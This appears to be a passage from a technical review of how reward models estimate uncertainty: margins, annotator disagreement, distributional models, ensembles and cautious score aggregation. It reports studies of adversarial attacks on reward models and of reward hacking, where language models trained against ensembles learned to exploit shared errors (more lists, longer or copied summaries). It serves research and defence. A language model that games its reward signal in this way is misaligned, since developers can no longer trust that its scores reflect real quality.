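A reward model that resists one kind of attack may still fail under another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, combined several kinds of adversarial training and tested the resulting models on pairs that every model had originally ranked correctly. The success rates of two kinds of automated attack fell from 93% to 63% and from 95% to 65%, but that of a third fell only from 99% to 97%. The attacks needed more steps on average, about 280 instead of 98 in one case, so the training made errors harder to find even where it didn't remove them. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same.

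The more robust reward models improved the final language model modestly. In head-to-head comparisons, an LLM judge preferred responses from models trained against them about 46% of the time, and responses from models trained against the ordinary reward model 39% to 43% of the time. The rest were ties.

The two retraining studies show that retraining can correct the sign of a margin. Neither measured calibration, so they do not show that retraining makes the size of the margin reliable.

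## Does a small margin show human disagreement or the model's ignorance?

A margin near zero implies that people would choose each response about half the time, but developers can't tell why from the margin alone. People may find the two responses equally good, or they may hold strong and opposing views. The reward model may also lack the data to predict what they prefer, and more training data would help only in that case. A developer who pays annotators to label the pairs with the smallest margins may therefore spend money on pairs where more labels won't help.

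### Different causes, same margin

Suppose that 70% of annotators favour response A with a personal margin of 3, and the other 30% favour B just as strongly. With a personal margin of 3, an annotator picks their favourite 95% of the time. The probability that a randomly picked annotator chooses A is then

0.7 × 0.953 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.681

The margin that fits this share is log(0.681 / 0.319), or 0.76. The same margin fits a population in which every annotator is close to indifferent and leans slightly towards A, with a personal margin of 0.76, whereas nobody in the first population is close to indifferent. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the pooled share, so collecting more data on this pair would not produce different margins for the two populations.

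A poorly trained model can also give 0.76 when the true share is 99%, for example because strong regularisation keeps all its margins near zero.

Pooling does no harm if the margin only has to predict a random annotator's choice. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judge each pair. Models trained on the share of votes for each response had smaller margins than models trained on the majority's choice. On a separate benchmark of human preferences, the models trained on vote shares had a Brier score of 0.236. Those trained on majority choices scored 0.295, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The smaller margins gave better probabilities but didn't show whether annotators were divided or indifferent.

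### Dividing the uncertainty into two parts

To separate the model's ignorance from the rest, researchers need more than one prediction for each pair. They can take several reward models that fit the training data about equally well and compare their probabilities. The comparison uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The appendix to *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition for preference pairs:

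total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + mutual information

The total is the entropy of the averaged probability. The first term on the right is aleatoric, because it is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right. The mutual information is epistemic. It is how much we would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which model was right.

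| Probability that people prefer A, from three models | Average | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 95%, 50%, 5% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.52 bits | 0.48 bits |

Both groups average 50%, so a user who saw only the average would treat them alike. In the second group, however, 48% of the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing which model to believe. *RewardUQ* also gives a variance-based measure, which puts this share at 54%.

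The meaning of the mutual information depends on what the members of the group represent. The formula also applies to the annotators in the earlier example, whose pooled choice has an entropy of 0.90 bits, of which 0.63 bits come from differences between the two camps. Here the mutual information measures human disagreement. More labels would not remove this uncertainty, but a model given the reader's camp could, so disagreement between people counts as aleatoric only for a model without that information.

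The split also depends on which quantities we assume are random. *RewardUQ* assumes that each response has one fixed true score and that only the label is random, so any uncertainty about the scores must be epistemic. Other researchers assume that the score itself varies, for instance between annotators, so uncertainty about the scores can also be aleatoric. Preference data alone may fit both assumptions.

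### Margins on pairs that divided annotators

If margins reflected human disagreement, they would be smaller on pairs that divided annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this with data and models from 2024, so their figures describe an earlier generation of reward models. They obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, whose annotators rate each response from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as split if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Annotators split on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

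The researchers read samples of the split pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, several of which could apply to one pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, often because some annotators wanted detail and others wanted a short answer. Vague prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server, and annotators differed over whether it should describe a server or act like one. Annotators also disagreed about formatting, literary taste and when a model should refuse.

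Factual mistakes and other errors contributed to 14% and 24% of the disagreements. A careful check might settle some of those, so not every disagreement is a difference of taste. The categories also depend partly on judgement, since the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same examples separately (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement).

They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models and measured average confidence in the higher-scoring response on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The table gives the results for the model trained on MultiPref's majority labels.

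| How annotators voted | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| They agreed on one response | 79% |
| Most called it a tie | 66% |
| They split | 80% |
| They split, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% |

Confidence was no lower on pairs where annotators disagreed than on pairs where they agreed. Only about 11% of MultiPref pairs fall in the last row, so the small rise to 82% may be chance, but confidence clearly didn't drop as expected. Margins did shrink when most annotators considered the responses equal, so in this experiment a small margin was better evidence of a tie than of a disagreement.

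A calibrated model may give some split pairs a probability well away from 50%. If 90% of all annotators prefer A, a panel of four will still split, with at least one supporter of each response, about a third of the time. But the model's average confidence should be lower on split pairs than on unanimous ones. Suppose half of all pairs have 90% support for one response and the other half have 60%. A perfectly calibrated model would then average 84% confidence on pairs where four annotators agree and 69% where they split.

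Zhang and colleagues also used small margins to detect pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. The AUROC was 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label lowered the MultiPref model's confidence, to 67% on agreed pairs, but did not help it detect disputes. This is surprising, because a Bradley-Terry model with enough votes should learn the pooled share of votes for each response. The likely obstacle is generalisation, since the model has to recognise from the text of a new pair that people will disagree about it. Three to five votes on each of roughly ten thousand pairs may not have been enough for it to learn this.

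Newer work shows that the answer also depends on who votes. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts label each pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined the pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, and found that the groups still disagreed substantially. Some of this disagreement is chance. If 70% of annotators in both groups preferred A, the groups would still contradict each other on 26% of the pairs where each was unanimous. But if the groups really do differ, a single margin fitted to both is wrong for each.

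The disagreement is easy to miss in averages. Both groups ranked the six language models in MultiPref in the same order, but *Whose Gold?* estimates an 86% chance that the same amount of disagreement would change the order of a ten-model leaderboard.

### Reward models that output a distribution

Some reward models predict a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. A response that everyone finds mediocre and one that people either love or hate could have the same average, but the second should have a much wider distribution.

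The most common version uses a normal distribution. For each response, the model outputs a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, s, which we can call the spread. The probability that people prefer A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in 2023, under the name distributional preference learning, along with a version that outputs a probability for each of several score levels. They wanted to account for hidden context, meaning influences on the annotator's choice that the model cannot see, such as the annotator's own values.

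Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with two of their own. One keeps the normal distributions but learns from graded votes, including ties. The other predicts how many annotators will rate a response 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and treats a high chance of a 1 or a 5 as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC for split pairs, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC for split pairs, HelpSteer2 |
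|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Normal distributions, binary votes | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Normal distributions, graded votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The distributions carry information about disagreement that the margin lacks, but even the best AUROC, 0.65, is modest. The model trained on binary votes also lost most of its ability to predict which response people prefer.

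### Why binary votes do not fix the spread

Part of the difficulty with binary votes is that, for a single pair, they determine only the ratio of the mean difference to the combined spread. Under the formula, a mean difference of 1 with a combined spread of 2 gives a 69% preference for A, and so does a difference of 0.1 with a combined spread of 0.2. Fang and colleagues prove that the problem persists across a whole dataset, because multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

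Comparisons with several opponents can reveal which responses have relatively wide distributions. Suppose that ordinary responses have a spread of 0.5, and consider a response with a mean of 0. It beats an ordinary response with a mean of −1 92% of the time if its own spread is 0.5, but only 63% of the time if its spread is 3. If the opponent's mean is 1 instead, those win rates become 8% and 37%. A divisive response therefore beats weak opponents less often, and strong ones more often, than an ordinary response with the same mean would. A single win rate of 63% would not show this, because an ordinary response with a mean just above its opponent's would win equally often.

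But most responses appear in only one comparison, so the network must estimate their spread from patterns it learns across similar responses, and different networks may learn different patterns. Fang and colleagues found that an ordinary normal-distribution model performed about as well as a Bradley-Terry model, and that its means and spreads were strongly correlated, so much of what looked like a separate estimate of uncertainty could be predicted from the score.

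Graded votes help because they fix the scale of the scores. Zhang and colleagues count a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie. A mean difference of 1 with a combined spread of 2 gives a 69% chance that A's score is higher, and so does a mean difference of 0.1 with a combined spread of 0.2. But the first predicts ties in about 17% of votes and the second in 98%, so the two are easy to tell apart.

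A strong preference among annotators can reflect either a large difference in quality or an ordinary difference on a prompt where people's judgements vary little. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that, among pairs in the HelpSteer3 dataset on which all the annotators except a held-out one favoured the same response, strong preferences predicted the held-out annotator's choice, but this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

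Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its quality has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. In general, the two shares give two equations in two unknowns, the mean and the spread, so they determine both.

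With these labels, the correlation between means and spreads weakened. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, with labels from a DeepSeek judge, improved from 73.2% to 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench. But its Brier score on the benchmark of human preferences was 0.239, no better than the 0.236 of the plain Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares.

The new spread also probably doesn't measure human disagreement. The team made the labels by applying thresholds to scores from another reward model or an LLM judge, so each response has one fixed answer per threshold and no record of how people differ. The labels also carry some of the stronger model's information about quality. The simpler reward models in the comparison did not receive this information, which may explain part of the gain in accuracy.

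### What a learned spread responds to

Preparing the training data can remove disagreement between annotators. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presented URM, an early model that predicts a normal distribution for ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The paper treats the distribution's variance as aleatoric uncertainty, and the largest gap between the scores of three such models as epistemic uncertainty. URM was trained on HelpSteer2, whose original release combined the annotators' ratings into one number per quality and left out the examples with the most disagreement. The variance could therefore reflect differences in ratings between similar responses, but little of the disagreement between annotators about the same response.

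The choice of loss matters too. Lou and colleagues tried two. The first maximises the likelihood of the ratings, and its best spread matches the actual scatter of ratings among responses that the model cannot tell apart. The second draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating. Averaged over many draws, this penalty is

(mean − rating)² + spread²

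which is lowest when the spread is zero, however much the ratings vary. Yet the second loss gave the better RewardBench score, 92.9 against 91.7. Good rankings are therefore no evidence that a model's spread means what its designers intended.

The probabilistic uncertain reward model of Sun and colleagues learns from binary preferences alone. It averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible scores of both responses, which pulls the result towards 50%. For example, a mean margin of 2 gives a probability of 88% with no spread and about 72% with a combined spread of 3. A mean margin of 0.94 with no spread would also give 72%, so we again can't tell from a single pair whether the cause is a small mean margin or a wide spread.

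The model's uncertainty measure is the average overlap between a response's score distribution and those of many other responses. The researchers chose overlap because a spread of 10 matters little if the mean scores are thousands of points apart. The measure therefore depends on the score as well as the spread. Two distributions with a spread of 1 overlap completely if they have the same mean, but their overlap is only 0.14 if the means are 4 points apart. As a result, a response with an extreme score can look more certain than one with an average score and the same spread.

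Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of uncertainty. To imitate inconsistent annotators, they reversed a growing share of the training labels. Uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should, because the labels became consistent in the opposite direction. To imitate ignorance, they gave the model mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text. Its average uncertainty was 0.046 to 0.065 on these datasets, compared with 0.031 on familiar chat. The measure responds to both causes, so it is useful for deciding when to distrust a score. But because it is one number, a developer can't tell from a high value whether to collect more data or accept that people disagree.

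A normal distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent readers split between high and low ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead has a language model assign a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. If half the readers would rate a response 1 and half would rate it 9, its distribution has peaks at both ratings, although the average is 5. The probability that A beats B is the sum of the probabilities of all rating pairs in which A's rating is higher.

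The paper presents this flexibility as a way to capture disagreement, but training on ordinary preference labels does little to encourage its use. As the paper shows, the training objective shifts the chosen response's probability towards 9 and the rejected one's towards 1. Two peaks can remain only if the network does not distinguish some chosen responses from rejected ones. Adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" lowered the ECE on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model. However, this test measures agreement with a single reference label per response, verified by GPT-4o and human reviewers, so it does not show that people disagree more about responses with two peaks.

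*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using the individual ratings from HelpSteer2 and the individual votes from MultiPref. Its learned distributions more often had several peaks when annotators disagreed more strongly. This is better evidence that a distribution's shape can reflect human disagreement, but a correlation across a dataset does not show what caused the peaks in any one example.

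### Sets of reward models that match the vote

Another approach represents disagreement with several complete reward models, each with its own consistent ranking of responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If three models have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and only the first two score A higher, the set predicts that 70% of annotators prefer A. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares.

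A small set of models is enough in principle. If each model copied the preferences of one randomly chosen annotator, the average squared error with k models would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 models would keep the typical error within 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a result of this kind and show that removing models that reflect extreme views need not add much error. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even when the exact vote shares are known.

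They therefore build the set one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who prefer each response.
2. Calculate the difference between the actual share and the set's prediction for every pair.
3. Train another reward model to predict these differences, and add it to the set.
4. Adjust all the weights to minimise the squared error, and repeat from step 2.

The team built sets of up to eight models from Llama-3-8B for four datasets. In one dataset, the votes were derived from reward models' scores instead of coming from people. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single model could reach by always siding with the majority. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

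This is a lenient standard, because the single model in the comparison has to predict either 0% or 100%. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators agree on a pair, and at that level of agreement the single model's squared error is at least 0.137. Predicting 50% would reduce the error to 0.017, and a Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.53 would have almost no error. The result shows that several definite rankings can together approximate a divided vote, but not that they predict vote shares better than a well-calibrated margin does.

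A developer can use each reward model in the set to train a separate language model. A system can then offer several answers or choose the one that suits a particular user, which a single compromise score doesn't allow. When Halpern and colleagues had the models rank 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts, the rankings within each set differed, though less clearly on the small dataset of Reddit summaries.

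The models in a set may not correspond to real groups of people, because very different populations can produce the same votes. If half of all people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50 to 50. Every pair also splits 50 to 50 if all six possible rankings are equally common. Yet nobody in the first population likes B best, while a third of people in the second do. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons of two responses cannot distinguish such populations, and that researchers would need to ask annotators for rankings or for their favourite among several responses.

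Pairwise calibration also ignores how strongly each model prefers a response, so an even split between voters with strong opposing preferences looks the same as one in which everybody chose at random. The models' votes match human votes only as far as the training generalises. Disagreement among the models may reflect disagreement among people when the kind of prompt is familiar, but on an unfamiliar one it may arise simply because each model makes different mistakes. The two cases can't be distinguished from the weights alone.

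## Does disagreement among several reward models reveal errors that one margin hides?

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, and the spread of their margins can be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The models should give similar margins unless the training data leave it unclear which response is better.

In the earlier example of substance and style, the training data fix only the sum of the two weights, a and b. Three ensemble members with a equal to 2, 1 and 0.5 agree on every familiar pair. When A leads on substance and B on style, their margins are 2, 0 and −1, so a developer can see that the data did not determine which response should score higher. But if training consistently produces a = 0.5, all three margins are −1, and the members make the same error with no disagreement to reveal it. An ensemble's value therefore depends on how much its members'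 errors differ.

### Ways to build an ensemble

The most direct method is to train several complete reward models with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting values of the new scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. Some developers also train each model on its own random sample of the pairs. The models usually start from the same pretrained language model, because pretraining a separate one for each would take far more computation. Even so, five full models need about five times the memory and computation of one. Other methods need less of both because their models share most of the network.

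| Method | Shared part | Source of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Several heads | A frozen language model, which turns the text into a list of numbers (an embedding) | Small networks that each turn the embedding into a score |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | The original weights of the language model | A small trained correction to the weights, plus a scoring layer, for each member |
| Dropout | All the weights | Random removal of parts of the embedding, repeated several times |
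| Bayesian last layer | A frozen language model and one scoring layer | A formula for the range of scoring weights that fit the data |

Reward heads that share a frozen language model can disagree only about how to use its embedding. If the model represents a true sentence and a fluent false one in the same way, no head can score them differently. Adapters can change the embedding itself. This may explain an earlier finding, cited in *UMM-RM* (2025), that adapter ensembles protected better than linear heads against reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors. But adapters add memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as a reason to look for lighter methods.

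The Bayesian method has no separate members. It starts from the differences between the two embeddings in each training pair. If d is that difference for a new pair, the uncertainty of the margin is

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = λI + the sum of d dᵀ over the training pairs

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The uncertainty is small in directions where the training pairs often differed and large where they rarely did. Suppose the embedding consists of substance and style, λ is 1, and in each of 100 training pairs the better response leads by one unit on both. For another pair of this kind, the uncertainty of the margin is 0.10. If one response leads by one unit on substance and the other by one unit on style, it is 1.41, or 14 times as large. If one response leads by one unit on substance and four on style, it is 2.1. A single margin would only grow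 with the gap in style, but this measure also reflects the lack of similar training pairs. This works only because the embedding in this example represents substance and style separately.

### Why the scores must be centred

Preference data determine the margins but not the level of the scores, so members can differ by a constant without disagreeing about any pair. Suppose three members score responses A and B as follows:

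| Member | Score of A | Score of B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | −7 | −9 | 2 |

The standard deviation of A's scores is 10, which suggests enormous uncertainty, but the standard deviation of the margins is 0.

The constants do no harm if a developer averages the scores, because they shift the average equally for every response to the prompt. They can do harm if the developer combines the scores in other ways. Member 3 always has the lowest score here, so an ensemble that takes the minimum uses only member 3's score, and one that takes the median uses only member 1's.

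Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give one remedy in *Helping or Herding?*, a Google study of reward-model ensembles. They add to the training loss a small multiple of the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. This term pulls the sum towards zero, so all three members in the table would move to about 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* uses the same term for its ensembles of heads and adapters, and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

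The term centres the scores on the training pairs, but the ensemble members' scores may still differ by a constant on new prompts. Measuring the spread of the margins, or of the probabilities computed from them, is safer because these constants cancel exactly.

The same problem affects a Bayesian last layer. Suppose the embedding contains a feature of the prompt, such as its topic, that has the same value for both responses. The feature cancels in every training pair, so the data don't constrain its weight. If its value is 3 and λ is 1, it adds 9 to the variance of each score but nothing to the variance of the margin. *RewardUQ* computes uncertainty separately for each response, so two responses can have wide, overlapping score ranges even when the data determine the margin well.

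Raw scores can exaggerate disagreement among reward models because they can include constants that cancel when two answers are compared. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for the same correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of that variation may come from such constants.

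### How well does disagreement predict error?

An early test, on models now several generations old, had discouraging results. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, and these models ranged from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The members differed in the starting values of their final layer and in the random sample of comparisons they trained on.

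The averaged predictions were well calibrated, and more so for larger models and datasets. The researchers then tried to use the ensemble for active learning, which means choosing the comparisons whose labels would teach the model most. This could save a lot of work, since they estimated that labeling 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison on which the members' probabilities varied most was no better than choosing at random. Choosing the one with the average probability closest to 50% was no better either, perhaps because many of those were close calls for people too.

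The failure might have come from the dataset or the selection rule rather than the uncertainty estimates, so Gleave and Irving tested the estimates directly. They trained one model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a smaller set of labels drawn from those probabilities, which let them calculate the error on every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. They report that disagreement explained about 13% of the variance in error at best.

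Even perfect uncertainty estimates would not have a correlation of 1 with the size of the error, because a model can be right by luck on a pair where its errors tend to be large. Suppose errors are normally distributed, and their standard deviation is twice as large on half the pairs as on the other half. An estimate that identified the two halves perfectly would have a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the size of the error. A correlation of 0.36 therefore doesn't prove that the estimates are bad, but it does mean that disagreement is a poor guide to the error on any particular pair.

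Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models in their ensemble were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, which also limits how much the reward models can differ.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this explanation the following year. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task to get 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. Reward models also rated a winner more highly if they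 shared pretraining with the model that picked it. Models with the same pretraining had inherited some of the same errors, which an ensemble of them would have missed.

### What *RewardUQ* found with newer models

*RewardUQ* compared four methods on language models from 2025:

- 20 small heads on a frozen language model;
- 8 low-rank adapters;
- 20 dropout samples from a model trained by direct preference optimisation;
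- a Bayesian linear last layer.

The researchers started from either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters already trained as reward models. To save compute, they tested adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 examples, and tested on RewardBench.

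Each method gives a range for each score, equal to the score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the ranges of the two responses do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A ranking score combines them:

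score = CT / (W + 0.2 × (1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2 × W)

where CT and CF are the two rates and W is the model's accuracy. Suppose two models are both right on 80% of pairs. The first is confident and right on 50% and confident and wrong on 5%, which gives a score of 0.46. The second is confident more often, with rates of 60% and 12%, and scores only 0.38.

The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings but fell behind the 20 heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods with a frozen language model did much better with a Skywork reward model than with a general Qwen3 model, where they trailed the adapters and dropout. *RewardUQ* suggests that most earlier work, which started from general language models, could have gained from a better starting point.

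Larger models brought diminishing returns in the ranking score, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence. However, the calibration plots show that the smaller models were also slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from 50%, though most were close to it.

Calibration looked good overall, with an ECE typically below 0.1 and an error in the probability bounds typically below 0.04, although the bound error rose sharply for the set of 20 heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These results partly reflect how the researchers chose the training settings. On held-out UltraFeedback data, they rejected any setting with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, then picked the remaining one with the best ranking score. The low errors therefore show that a developer can find well-calibrated settings, but not that a typical ensemble will be calibrated without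 such a search. The bound error is also easy to keep low because it rises only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so a model that gave every pair a range from 0% to 100% would have a bound error of zero.

The comparison also does not show whether the uncertainty estimates add anything to the margin. If a method gave every response the same uncertainty, its score ranges would fail to overlap exactly when the margin exceeded a fixed threshold, so it could earn a good ranking score from the margin alone. A test of whether disagreement reveals hidden errors would compare pairs with the same margin and check whether those with more disagreement were wrong more often. *RewardUQ* did not run this test. It also ran no reinforcement learning, so its results apply to fixed benchmark responses, not responses a language model has learned to write for a high score.

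### Lowering the scores of uncertain responses

In best-of-N and RLHF, developers can use disagreement to make the scores more cautious. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five members all score response A at 5, but score response B at 9, 8, 8, 7 and −2. The last row of the table uses a formula from a 2026 paper, explained below.

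| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 6 |
| Minimum | 5 | −2 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 5 | −2.2 |
| Exponential average (β = 1) | 5 | −0.4 |

The mean ranks B higher, and the other rules rank A higher. The cautious choice, A, is right only if the fifth member's low score for B reflects a real fault in B rather than that member's own error.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of OpenAI's 2022 overoptimisation experiments, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five reward models, each with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, the gold score never fell when they combined the ensemble's scores by taking the minimum or by penalising variance. When they took the mean, the gold score eventually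 fell if the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules finished ahead of a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for drifting from the starting model. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. The variance among the ensemble's scores suggests why the cautious rules helped. With noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold during training when the language model optimised the mean score, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. The language model trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some members overrated.

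These results date from 2023 and depend on a synthetic standard of quality. Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained on real human preferences, found smaller differences between the rules. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

Hahami and colleagues show how the rules are related. They treat the score as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can shift its distribution towards low values, at a cost set by β. The worst outcome for the developer is

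cautious score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

The formula gives the mean when β is very large, because the adversary can change little, and the minimum when β is close to zero. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the formula gives exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the variance penalty is a special case. The paper suggests using the same β as in the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so there is no extra parameter to tune. The paper is theoretical and does not test this choice.

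The variance penalty can push the combined score below every member's score, which the exact formula can never do. This happens with response B, whose scores are far from normal, with one low outlier, and whose combined score is −2.2. The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a penalty that suits one reward model can be far too strong for another that ranks the responses in the same order.

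Small ensembles also give noisy variance estimates. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from 5 members has a typical error of 71%, even if the scores are normally distributed. The same formula gives an error of 100% with 3 members and 22% with 42. This drop in error may partly explain why Gleave and Irving's correlation rose with ensemble size.

Some evidence suggests that penalizing disagreement among reward models makes training more predictable without improving the average result. Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the drift penalty for each response by the variance of its score across ten reward models, so that the language model could move freely only towards responses on which they agreed. They trained 80 GPT-2 models with this rule and 80 with the ordinary penalty, and judged the results with a larger reward model. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of runs ended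 below the starting model, compared with 5% under the new rule. Average quality did not differ significantly. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Also, if the typical variance is above 1, the rule strengthens the penalty overall, which would by itself keep the runs closer together.

Keeping the language model close to its original behaviour before training it against a reward model is another kind of caution, and it may backfire. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by direct preference optimisation, using three strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original model. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the reward. They measured reward hacking by adding up the amounts by which the reward rose faster than true accuracy, with both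 measured relative to their starting values.

| Strength of the earlier drift penalty | Reward hacking | Average disagreement among the three reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most cautious starting point had the most reward hacking. Its responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed about them slightly more. If this result holds up, closeness to the training data is not a reliable sign that the scores are safe to optimise.

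But the evidence is thin. Three settings would fall in this order by chance one time in six. For most of the training, the gap between reward and accuracy was negative, meaning that relative accuracy had risen more than relative reward. In one run the gap reached −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would produce values of that size, because the measure then divides by a tiny constant. Sahoo and colleagues propose that a strong penalty reduces the variety of the model's responses, but the measured variety was almost the same in all three versions, and the derivation in their appendix implies that a stronger penalty should increase variety. The study did not test a penalty on disagreement, so it is not evidence against the cautious rules above.

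### Errors that all members share

Ensembles are more useful when their members are pretrained separately, as Gleave and Irving had suspected. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to choose summaries by best-of-N. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's usual output 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Ensembles with separate pretraining were also the least prone to overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

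They still failed in ways that their disagreement did not reveal. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that language models acquired in training because every member of the ensemble rewarded them:

- The share of chatbot answers containing a list rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data, where lists were equally common in chosen and rejected responses.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
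- The same summaries copied much longer stretches of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out most numbers.

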